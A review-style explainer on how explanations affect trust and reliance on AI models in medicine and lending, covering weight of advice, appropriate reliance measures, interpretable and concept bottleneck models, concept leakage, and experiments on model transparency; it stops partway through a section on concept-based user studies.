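# Explanations and trust in AI: how clinicians and financial professionals respond to interpretable models

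## What is warranted trust, and how is it measured?

Doctors, lenders and other professionals increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial-intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn patterns from past cases and use them to estimate quantities or predict outcomes. For example, a doctor might judge from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along, and then see a model's estimate of 214 days. A loan officer might have ten applications to approve or refuse, each with a model's recommendation. Both models are usually right but sometimes wrong, and it is hard to tell from the output alone whether a model is right in a particular case. Researchers in explainable AI try to help by providing some account of how the model reached its output.

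A common claim is that explanations make people trust a model more, and that this added trust is justified. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collected versions of the claim from journals, companies and a standards body. One, from an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, is that opening algorithms to interpretation is "a necessary first step" for trust. Shen disagrees, and points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. The example shows that people can trust a device they don't understand, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation would make them trust it more, or whether that added trust would be justified.

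### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in AI comes from older research on autopilots and industrial control systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for AI advice means how far a person's decision moves towards the model's recommendation.

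Trust and reliance often go together, though Lee and See note that "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

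People can trust and rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another of their examples, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, over-trust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. They also say trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes by a corresponding amount when the system's capability changes. A loan officer who trusts a model that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of the two.

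For single decisions, the corresponding idea is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right, or better than the user, and not otherwise. Users over-rely when they follow advice they should have rejected, and under-rely when they reject advice they should have followed.

### What makes trust warranted

Calibration concerns the amount of trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) also consider its source. On their account, a person always trusts a model with respect to some "contract", a specified behaviour such as predicting correctly for a certain kind of patient. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's ability to keep the contract, so that a change in that ability would change the trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

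Their illustration is a model with a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But if someone made the model's predictions worse without changing the interface, that user's trust would not fall, which means it was unwarranted even while the model was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, saying that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted. A doctor can trust a model the right amount for a bad reason, and nobody would notice until the hospital installed a worse version.

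Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. The loan officer can be said to trust a credit score because a wrong score may lead to a default, and the officer knows this and wants to avoid it.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust rests on observed behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust rests on reasoning, as when they might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, and only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers good reasoning for the task. A layperson who reads a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) for an expert task may follow every step and still have no basis for trusting it. If explanations can produce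 warranted trust in anyone, they should therefore do so in experts.

The same paper also describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern would not change the model's accuracy, but it would let the loan officer tell when to follow the model, giving the officer grounds to trust it in some cases and not in others.

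An explanation that reveals a model is unreliable should lower people's trust in it, and Jacovi and colleagues count greater distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explanation. An increase in trust is therefore a success only if the model deserved it.

### Asking people

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Trust is an attitude, so it is reasonable to ask people about it, and there is no obvious other way to measure the attitude itself. But ratings predict behaviour poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means self-report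 accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how misleading a questionnaire can be when used alone. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Half also saw which words had most influenced the model's classification. Average trust was about the same with these explanations (4.40) as without them (4.45). But when a person's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the person switched 38.9% of the time with explanations, compared with 29.6% without them. The statistical evidence for that increase is borderline (p = 0.05), but the questionnaire alone would not have detected it.

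Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing bad happens to them if the model is wrong.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure reliance directly by asking for an estimate before and after the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the model's that the final estimate covers:

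weight of advice = (final − first) / (model − first)

Suppose the doctor who first estimated 200 days, then saw the model's estimate of 214, settles on 209. The weight of advice is (209 − 200) / (214 − 200) = 9/14, or about 0.64. A value of 0 means that the doctor kept the original estimate, 0.5 that the final estimate is halfway between the two, and 1 that the doctor adopted the model's figure. The value is below 0 if the doctor moves away from the advice and above 1 if the doctor overshoots it.

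Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who used this measure in a study of sonographers, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that it measures reliance, although some authors call it a measure of trust. It becomes unstable when the first estimate is already close to the model's, because the denominator approaches zero, so they left out cases where the two were within a week of each other. An average can also hide different habits. A mean of 0.64 could come from a doctor who always moves about two thirds of the way to the model's estimate, or from one who adopts it fully in 64% of cases and ignores it in the rest.

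A larger problem is that the formula doesn't include the true value. If the pregnancy is really 216 days along, the doctor was right to move towards the model's estimate of 214. If it is 198 days along, the same move increased the error from 2 days to 11. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model with the doctor's first estimate. Moving towards the model counts as appropriate reliance if the model was closer to the truth, and as over-reliance if it was not. Failing to move towards a closer model counts as under-reliance. Because this judges the behaviour and not the result, a move can count as over-reliance even when it improves the estimate. If the true figure is 205 days, the doctor's first estimate was off by 5 days and the model's by 9, so moving towards the model was over-reliance, even though the final answer of 209 is off by only 4.

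### Agreement and accuracy

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the model's. If the model is right about eight of the loan officer's ten applications, an officer who always agrees with it also gets eight right. A second officer rejects one of the model's right answers and both wrong ones. This officer agrees in only 70% of cases but gets nine right. A third officer also agrees in 70% of cases, but rejects three of the right answers and accepts both wrong ones, and gets five right.

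| Officer | Agreement | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 |
| Rejects one right and both wrong answers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 9 |
| Rejects three right answers | 7 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 5 |

So more agreement doesn't mean trust is more warranted. The officer who agreed every time showed no sign of responding to the model's reliability, and would have accepted ten wrong answers just as readily.

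Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the general relation between reliance and accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time and a user follows it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the user rejects. They also show that a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong will not, on average, beat a better-than-chance model by overriding it. If our officer rejected three of the ten recommendations at random, the expected score would be 6.2, compared with 8 for accepting all ten.

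Accuracy matters to the patient and the bank, but it is ambiguous evidence about trust. An officer who accepts the model's recommendations at random half the time can expect five correct decisions out of ten. An explanation that merely persuades this officer to accept everything raises the score to eight without making the officer any better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two kinds of explanation both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow the model less often, and only when it is right, while with the other they follow it in 90% of cases and are wrong whenever they override it.

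The remedy is to split the results by whether the model was right, as the middle columns of the table do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding explanations to the advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

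### What the person would have decided alone

Even the split figures don't show whether the advice changed an officer's mind, since an officer who accepts right advice may have held the same view already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

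Suppose that the second officer, who made nine correct decisions, had reached the right answer alone in seven of the ten cases, including the two where the model was wrong. In the other three cases, the officer was wrong at first and the model was right. The officer switched in two of those three, so relative AI reliance is 2/3. The officer also kept the right answer both times the model was wrong, so relative self-reliance is 2/2. Agreement was 70%, but the advice changed only two decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a related measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. This officer initially disagreed with the model five times and switched twice, so the switch fraction is 2/5. Like agreement, it doesn't show whether the switches were wise.

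Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked to answer before seeing the model's advice may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings the advice is on the screen from the start. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed took a first answer. When user and model agree from the outset and are both right, some researchers count this as appropriate reliance and others exclude it, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and their rates may not carry over to doctors and loan officers.

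All these measures describe what people feel or do, but warranted trust depends on why they feel or do it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a direct test in which the experimenter measures trust, changes the model's real reliability, and measures trust again. For the loan officer, the experimenter might replace a model that is right in eight cases out of ten with one that is right in five, without announcing the change. If the officer's ratings and acceptance of advice don't change, they were based on something other than reliability, perhaps the interface or the mere presence of an explanation. The second measurement should come after some of the new errors have come to light, because an officer whose trust is based on the model's track record can't respond before then.

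## What makes a model interpretable, and what does a concept-based explanation show?

An explanation could warn a loan officer that a model has got worse before its errors come to light, but only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it matches what the expert expected to see, without being faithful, and an expert who sees only the explanation may have no way to tell.

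Developers can explain a model in two ways. They can build an inherently interpretable model, whose computational steps people can read, or they can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of a black box's outputs. A black box is a model whose users can't follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because a company keeps it secret.

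### Models that people can read

A credit scorecard is about the simplest interpretable model there is. Suppose a lender gives points for three things and approves anyone who has at least 60:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Stable income for two years | 30 |
| No missed payment in the past year | 40 |
| Debts below a third of income | 20 |

An applicant with a stable income and low debts, but one missed payment, scores 50 points and is refused. The loan officer can see that the missed payment took off 40 points, and that without it the applicant would have had 90. If the bank recorded the payment wrongly, the officer can fix the entry and add up the points again. The scorecard needs no separate explanation because adding up the points is the whole computation.

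Additive models keep the adding up but replace the fixed points with a curve for each input:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

The curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply. Because the model only adds the contributions together, a doctor can inspect one curve at a time and ask whether it makes medical sense.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to the model, asthma lowered the risk. This pattern was in the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might therefore have sent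 these patients home. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it, but a neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without a visible term for them to find.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma died less often there too. The term looked wrong only to readers who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

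Images don't come as a list of meaningful inputs, so a readable model for them has to work differently. Prototype models compare parts of a new image with stored examples from the training data and compute the prediction from the similarities. In an example from Huy, Tran and colleagues' *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), the model predicts pulmonary oedema because a chest X-ray resembles stored examples of fluid in the lung (similarity 0.85) and abnormal heart size (0.88). In their illustration of how a doctor might respond, the doctor sees that the heart is normal and rejects that concept. The doctor also draws boxes on the image to mark which regions the model should use or ignore, and the prediction changes to tuberculosis. Earlier prototype models are harder to read because they show that two image patches are similar, but experts have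 to work out what the patches have in common.

### Explanations added afterwards

Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations that score how much each input contributed to the output. For images, they are usually heatmaps called saliency maps. Rudin objects that such a map shows which part of the image the network is using but not what it does with that part. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. A developer who shows only the map for the correct answer can therefore give users false confidence in both the map and the model.

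Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, by El Shawi and Al-Mallah, presents a method for producing them for a random forest. The forest combines many decision trees to predict patients' risk of death from their medical records. For each patient, the method samples similar patients and fits one small decision tree to the forest's outputs for them, using concepts that clinicians defined, such as hypertension. One patient's tree gives a high risk because of hypertension, obesity and dyslipidaemia (abnormal levels of fat in the blood), and would give a low risk without the dyslipidaemia. This counterfactual describes the small tree rather than the forest. The small trees matched the forest's outputs about 88% of the time, so for some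 patients the forest would still predict a high risk after the change.

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation completely faithful to a black box would equal the black box, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model reached them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, which would suggest that a person was rated high-risk because they are black, although the original model never used race. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also finds that explanation methods in that field are unstable and have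 limited fidelity to the models' logic.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models wherever possible. She says these models are usually as accurate as black boxes, contrary to what many people believe, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as age or number of past offences. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending, is no more accurate than three simple rules about age and past crimes. It also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error.

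Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that thorough validation on varied groups of patients protects people better. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a related view that health professionals care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how it was produced.

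In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, validation supports extrinsic trust, while a readable model can support intrinsic trust. The pneumonia model shows why validation may not be enough, since it would have passed the usual tests. But reading a model can't replace testing it, because a doctor who finds every curve in an additive model sensible still doesn't know how often the model is right or whether it suits patients at another hospital.

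Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful data. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep neural networks have made large gains, but argues that some forms of it need not reduce accuracy there either.

### The concept bottleneck model, step by step

Concept-based explanations use the expert's own terms, such as "bone spur" or "irregular border", because points assigned to each pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes concepts that take part in the prediction from concepts that researchers use to analyse a finished model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea for building concepts into the prediction.

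An encoder g, usually a neural network, turns the input x into concept scores, c = g(x). In many versions, each score is roughly the probability that the concept is present. A predictor f, often a simple one, then computes the answer from the scores alone, y = f(c). The concepts are a bottleneck because all the predictor's information about the input comes through them. Training such a model normally requires examples labelled with both the answer and the concepts.

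Suppose a model estimates whether a skin lesion is a melanoma from three concepts:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69. A dermatologist who sees that the pigment network is normal can set the first score to 0, a correction called a concept intervention. The total then falls to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27.

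The arithmetic is the same as in the scorecard, but the lender looks up a missed payment in a record, whereas the encoder estimates a pigment network from pixels. The encoder is usually still a black box, so the dermatologist can see that it scored the network at 0.9 and how that score affects the result, but not why it gave that score.

An intervention also shows only what the model would predict, not what would happen to the patient. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling that correlates with arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's swelling score can improve its prediction, even if reducing the patient's swelling would do nothing for the arthritis. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes.

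Koh and colleagues tested these models on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Replacing the model's scores for two concepts with the true values from the dataset's labels cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor took part, so this result shows what well-chosen and correct interventions could achieve.

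The knee model was also harder to interpret than a linear model because its predictor f was a small neural network, with no simple list of weights. When Koh and colleagues replaced f with a linear predictor like the one in the table, interventions helped less, and they could not say why.

The amount of accuracy lost by using a bottleneck depends on the task. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, measured how well models rank cancers above benign cases, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Basing the diagnosis only on predicted concepts lowered the score from 93.5 to 91.8 on breast ultrasound and from 82.4 to 81.8 on mammography. When the task was identifying 200 bird species, a bottleneck lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%. Their own system avoids this loss by predicting the diagnosis directly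 from image features, with the concepts predicted alongside. It did best on all three tasks, but its concepts are no longer steps in the diagnosis, so correcting one would not change the predicted diagnosis.

Researchers can also look for the concepts inside a black-box model that has already been trained. Koh and colleagues tried this on the knee X-rays by training simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. The classifiers' average error in predicting the concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for bottleneck models. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, examined a popular method that represents each concept as a direction in the network's activity. A concept's direction can differ in effect between layers, mix the concept with related ones, and depend on where the concept appears in the image. Any of these can make the explanation misleading.

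### Wrong concepts and hidden information

Even in a true bottleneck model, the displayed concepts can be wrong while the diagnosis is right. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five collections of medical images, about 46% of a standard concept bottleneck model's correct diagnoses had at least one error among the concepts with the most weight. Doctors would miss these errors if they checked only the diagnosis, but checking the concepts may make them lose trust in a model that diagnosed correctly.

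A subtler problem is leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. For example, suppose a second skin lesion is benign but also has an atypical pigment network. It has another feature typical of benign lesions, for which the model has no concept, and the encoder has learned to lower the network score to 0.6 when that feature is present. With scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the total is −0.1 and the probability of melanoma is 0.48. The dermatologist sees that the network is definitely present and sets its score to 1. This removes the hidden information about the benign feature, so the total rises to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67, making the prediction worse even though the correction was accurate.

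Leakage can arise because training rewards correct final answers, and the encoder can improve them by passing on extra information along with the concepts. Koh and colleagues found that when they trained the encoder and predictor together and gave the concepts too little weight, replacing concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. One safeguard is to train the predictor separately on true concept labels, so it never learns to use hidden signals. In the knee experiment, this method gave the best results once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly worse results without corrections.

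*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that leakage can be the source of a model's accuracy, so high accuracy is no evidence that the model is free of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore tests for leakage by scrambling the concepts. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. A model that got its concepts automatically, without human labels, leaked strongly. Its predictor was using information about the answer contained in the exact values of the concept scores.

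*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates a leakage score by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. One of the four designs it tested scored almost zero, but only because that model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the displayed concepts explain the answer.

### Is leakage a fault?

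Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that useful models often need leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Most researchers have treated leakage as something to remove. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model designed not to leak was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed channels was right 73.3% of the time. The second model predicted the named concepts about as well and benefited more from corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the non-leaking model's top five, about the same overlap as between two non-leaking models.

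These results depended on Espinosa Zarlenga training the model with an extra penalty for errors that remain once every concept has its true value. Without this penalty, some leaking models hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when both the extra channels contain the information about the answer that the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept is in the part of the model that a correction changes.

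One objection is that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. It seems to me too quick to treat incomplete explanations and reasoning that users cannot reconstruct as the same problem.

A strict bottleneck model may capture too little information about birds, but the concepts it displays are everything its predictor used. If the model also has 500 unnamed channels, a user can't tell whether the concepts or the channels determined a particular prediction.

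Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, weakened the case for benign leakage. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, they proved that meeting the two conditions doesn't make corrections safe. However closely a model meets them, there are possible cases where correcting a concept does arbitrarily large harm. The predictor learns to combine the concept scores with the hidden channels, and may learn to compensate for the encoder's usual mistakes. A correction changes the score but not the hidden channels, so this compensation then pushes the answer the wrong way.

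They also tested the problem on birds, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty worked as intended once all 50 were correct, but 91.2% of the sequences passed through at least one point where the average error was higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each correction that makes predictions worse reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The increases in error were mostly small, and smaller still with the new penalty, but a doctor who corrects two of 50 concepts and stops is relying on a prediction from one of these intermediate points.

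### Fewer concepts, and more reliable ones

Few users would check 50 concepts for every case. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, put the practical upper limit at 32 concepts, based on user studies. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, showed participants only six to limit mental effort. A short list is easier to check but more likely to be incomplete, which lowers accuracy or encourages leakage.

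Nahiduzzaman and colleagues partly address this problem by choosing different concepts for each patient. Their system, ReCAP, selects one finding at a time, based on which should best separate the remaining diagnoses. It lets the concept predictor abstain when uncertain, and finally drops any finding that makes no difference to the diagnosis. Compared with the strongest earlier method, ReCAP reduced the share of correct diagnoses that rested on at least one wrong concept from 27.1% to 9.6%. It also displayed an average of 2.0 concepts instead of 4.7 and was slightly more accurate. The paper proves a guarantee about how efficiently the system selects findings, but this guarantee does not limit how many of the displayed concepts are wrong.

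Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, offer a guarantee about the concepts themselves. Their method displays a set of possible concept values that contains the true values with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. It uses past cases with known concepts to set the cut-off for inclusion, then removes combinations that contradict the plausible answers. If the task is to add two handwritten digits and 10 is not a plausible total, the method removes the pair 4 and 6.

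In the basic version of the method, 90% certainty about ten concepts together requires 99% certainty about each, which makes the sets larger. Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a version that avoids this and lets users limit the size of the sets. For a yes-or-no concept such as "irregular streaks", the only larger set is "present or absent", which gives the doctor no information. The guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off, so the chance of an error for a particular patient may be higher or lower than 10%.

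## If two models give the same answers, is the transparent one trusted more?

Researchers can test whether people trust a model more when they can see how it works by giving different groups the same predictions and varying only how much of the model each group sees. One group might see the weights in a formula, while another sees only its answers. People who based their trust only on accuracy would, on average, trust both versions equally. The readable version could still be more useful if it helped people spot which answers to reject, as doctors spotted the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

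Most participants in these experiments were lay people, who priced apartments, sorted emails or played cards. The results may not apply to doctors and loan officers, who are better able to judge a model's reasoning.

### What people say they want

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked 320 online workers to rate descriptions of decisions made with AI. Each person read one about planning meals and one about setting a prison sentence. The descriptions varied in several ways, including whether someone examining the model could understand exactly why it made its decision. On a four-point scale of trustworthiness, people gave processes with interpretable models an average of 2.4 and those with black boxes 2.1. Interpretability accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings once the analysis had allowed for the other factors, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. People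 also thought the interpretable models would be more consistent, although nothing they had read suggested this.

For *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021), Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues surveyed 450 students in an operations management class, and 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. Students in the class then used an algorithm's advice to choose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. The advice was optimal, but students who received an explanation of the algorithm followed it less often than those who didn't.

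### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear formula. One version used only bathrooms and floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only the predictions.

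In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. One group had no model. The others first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The two versions of the model made the same prediction, after rounding, for all but one of the twelve apartments.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations (estimated from the test statistics). But their final price estimates were not significantly closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people using it.

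People with the two-feature formula did report slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. In a study that relied on questionnaires, this would have counted as greater trust. In the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median, even the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for the odd layout, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the bathroom weight, and so might have noticed the problem, stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. On the other unusual apartment, a real one with one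 bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula also led to larger errors, and people with any model did worse than people with none.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People reading a formula might have paid less attention to the apartment. Or they might have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, since knowing the formula let them correctly guess that it would be high. People with a black box guessed lower because they tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout.

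In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message in red pointed out the apartment's unusual layout, people corrected the model more, and the difference between the formula and the black box was no longer significant. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted them from the apartment.

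In a pilot study, people who had used the transparent two-feature formula made initial estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing it, probably because they had learned the weights. A measure of agreement would count this as following the model's advice, even though they hadn't seen it yet.

These results come from one kind of model and one task. People could see all eight features of each apartment, so a formula that used only two of them may have looked crude.

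### Models that look too simple

Haubitz and colleagues tested whether a model can lose influence by looking crude. They asked 509 online workers to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past sales, then revise their forecasts after seeing an algorithm's. Everyone saw the same algorithmic forecasts, but one group learned nothing about the method, another learned that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third received an explanation of a neural network.

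| What people knew of the method | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Weight of advice | Average error in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 |

The group that understood the algorithm best used its advice least and made errors 21.4% larger than those of the group that knew nothing about it. The algorithm's average error was only 66 units, so every group would have done better to follow it more. Its method, averaging, was the best one for these data because demand fluctuated around a constant level.

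People in the two informed groups also rated whether the method was complex enough for the task. Weight of advice was about 15 percentage points lower for each point by which they judged it too simple, but did not differ significantly when they judged it too complex. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, concludes that this perception matters, rather than the algorithm itself. The neural-network explanation increased reliance on good advice, but people had no evidence that the network worked well, so a description of a badly trained one might have impressed them just as much.

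A field experiment with professionals found a similar pattern. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. Half of the decisions came with advice from a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*).

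The employees accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often than the simple model's. In interviews, they described making up stories about why the simple model gave a surprising answer, and then overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

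This experiment isolates the effect of transparency less cleanly than the others, because the two models gave different advice. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which gave them another reason to accept it.

### Showing concepts instead of weights

A concept bottleneck model might avoid some of these problems, because a user can compare a concept such as "striped chest" with the case in front of them. Bogani and colleagues tested this in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a white throat.

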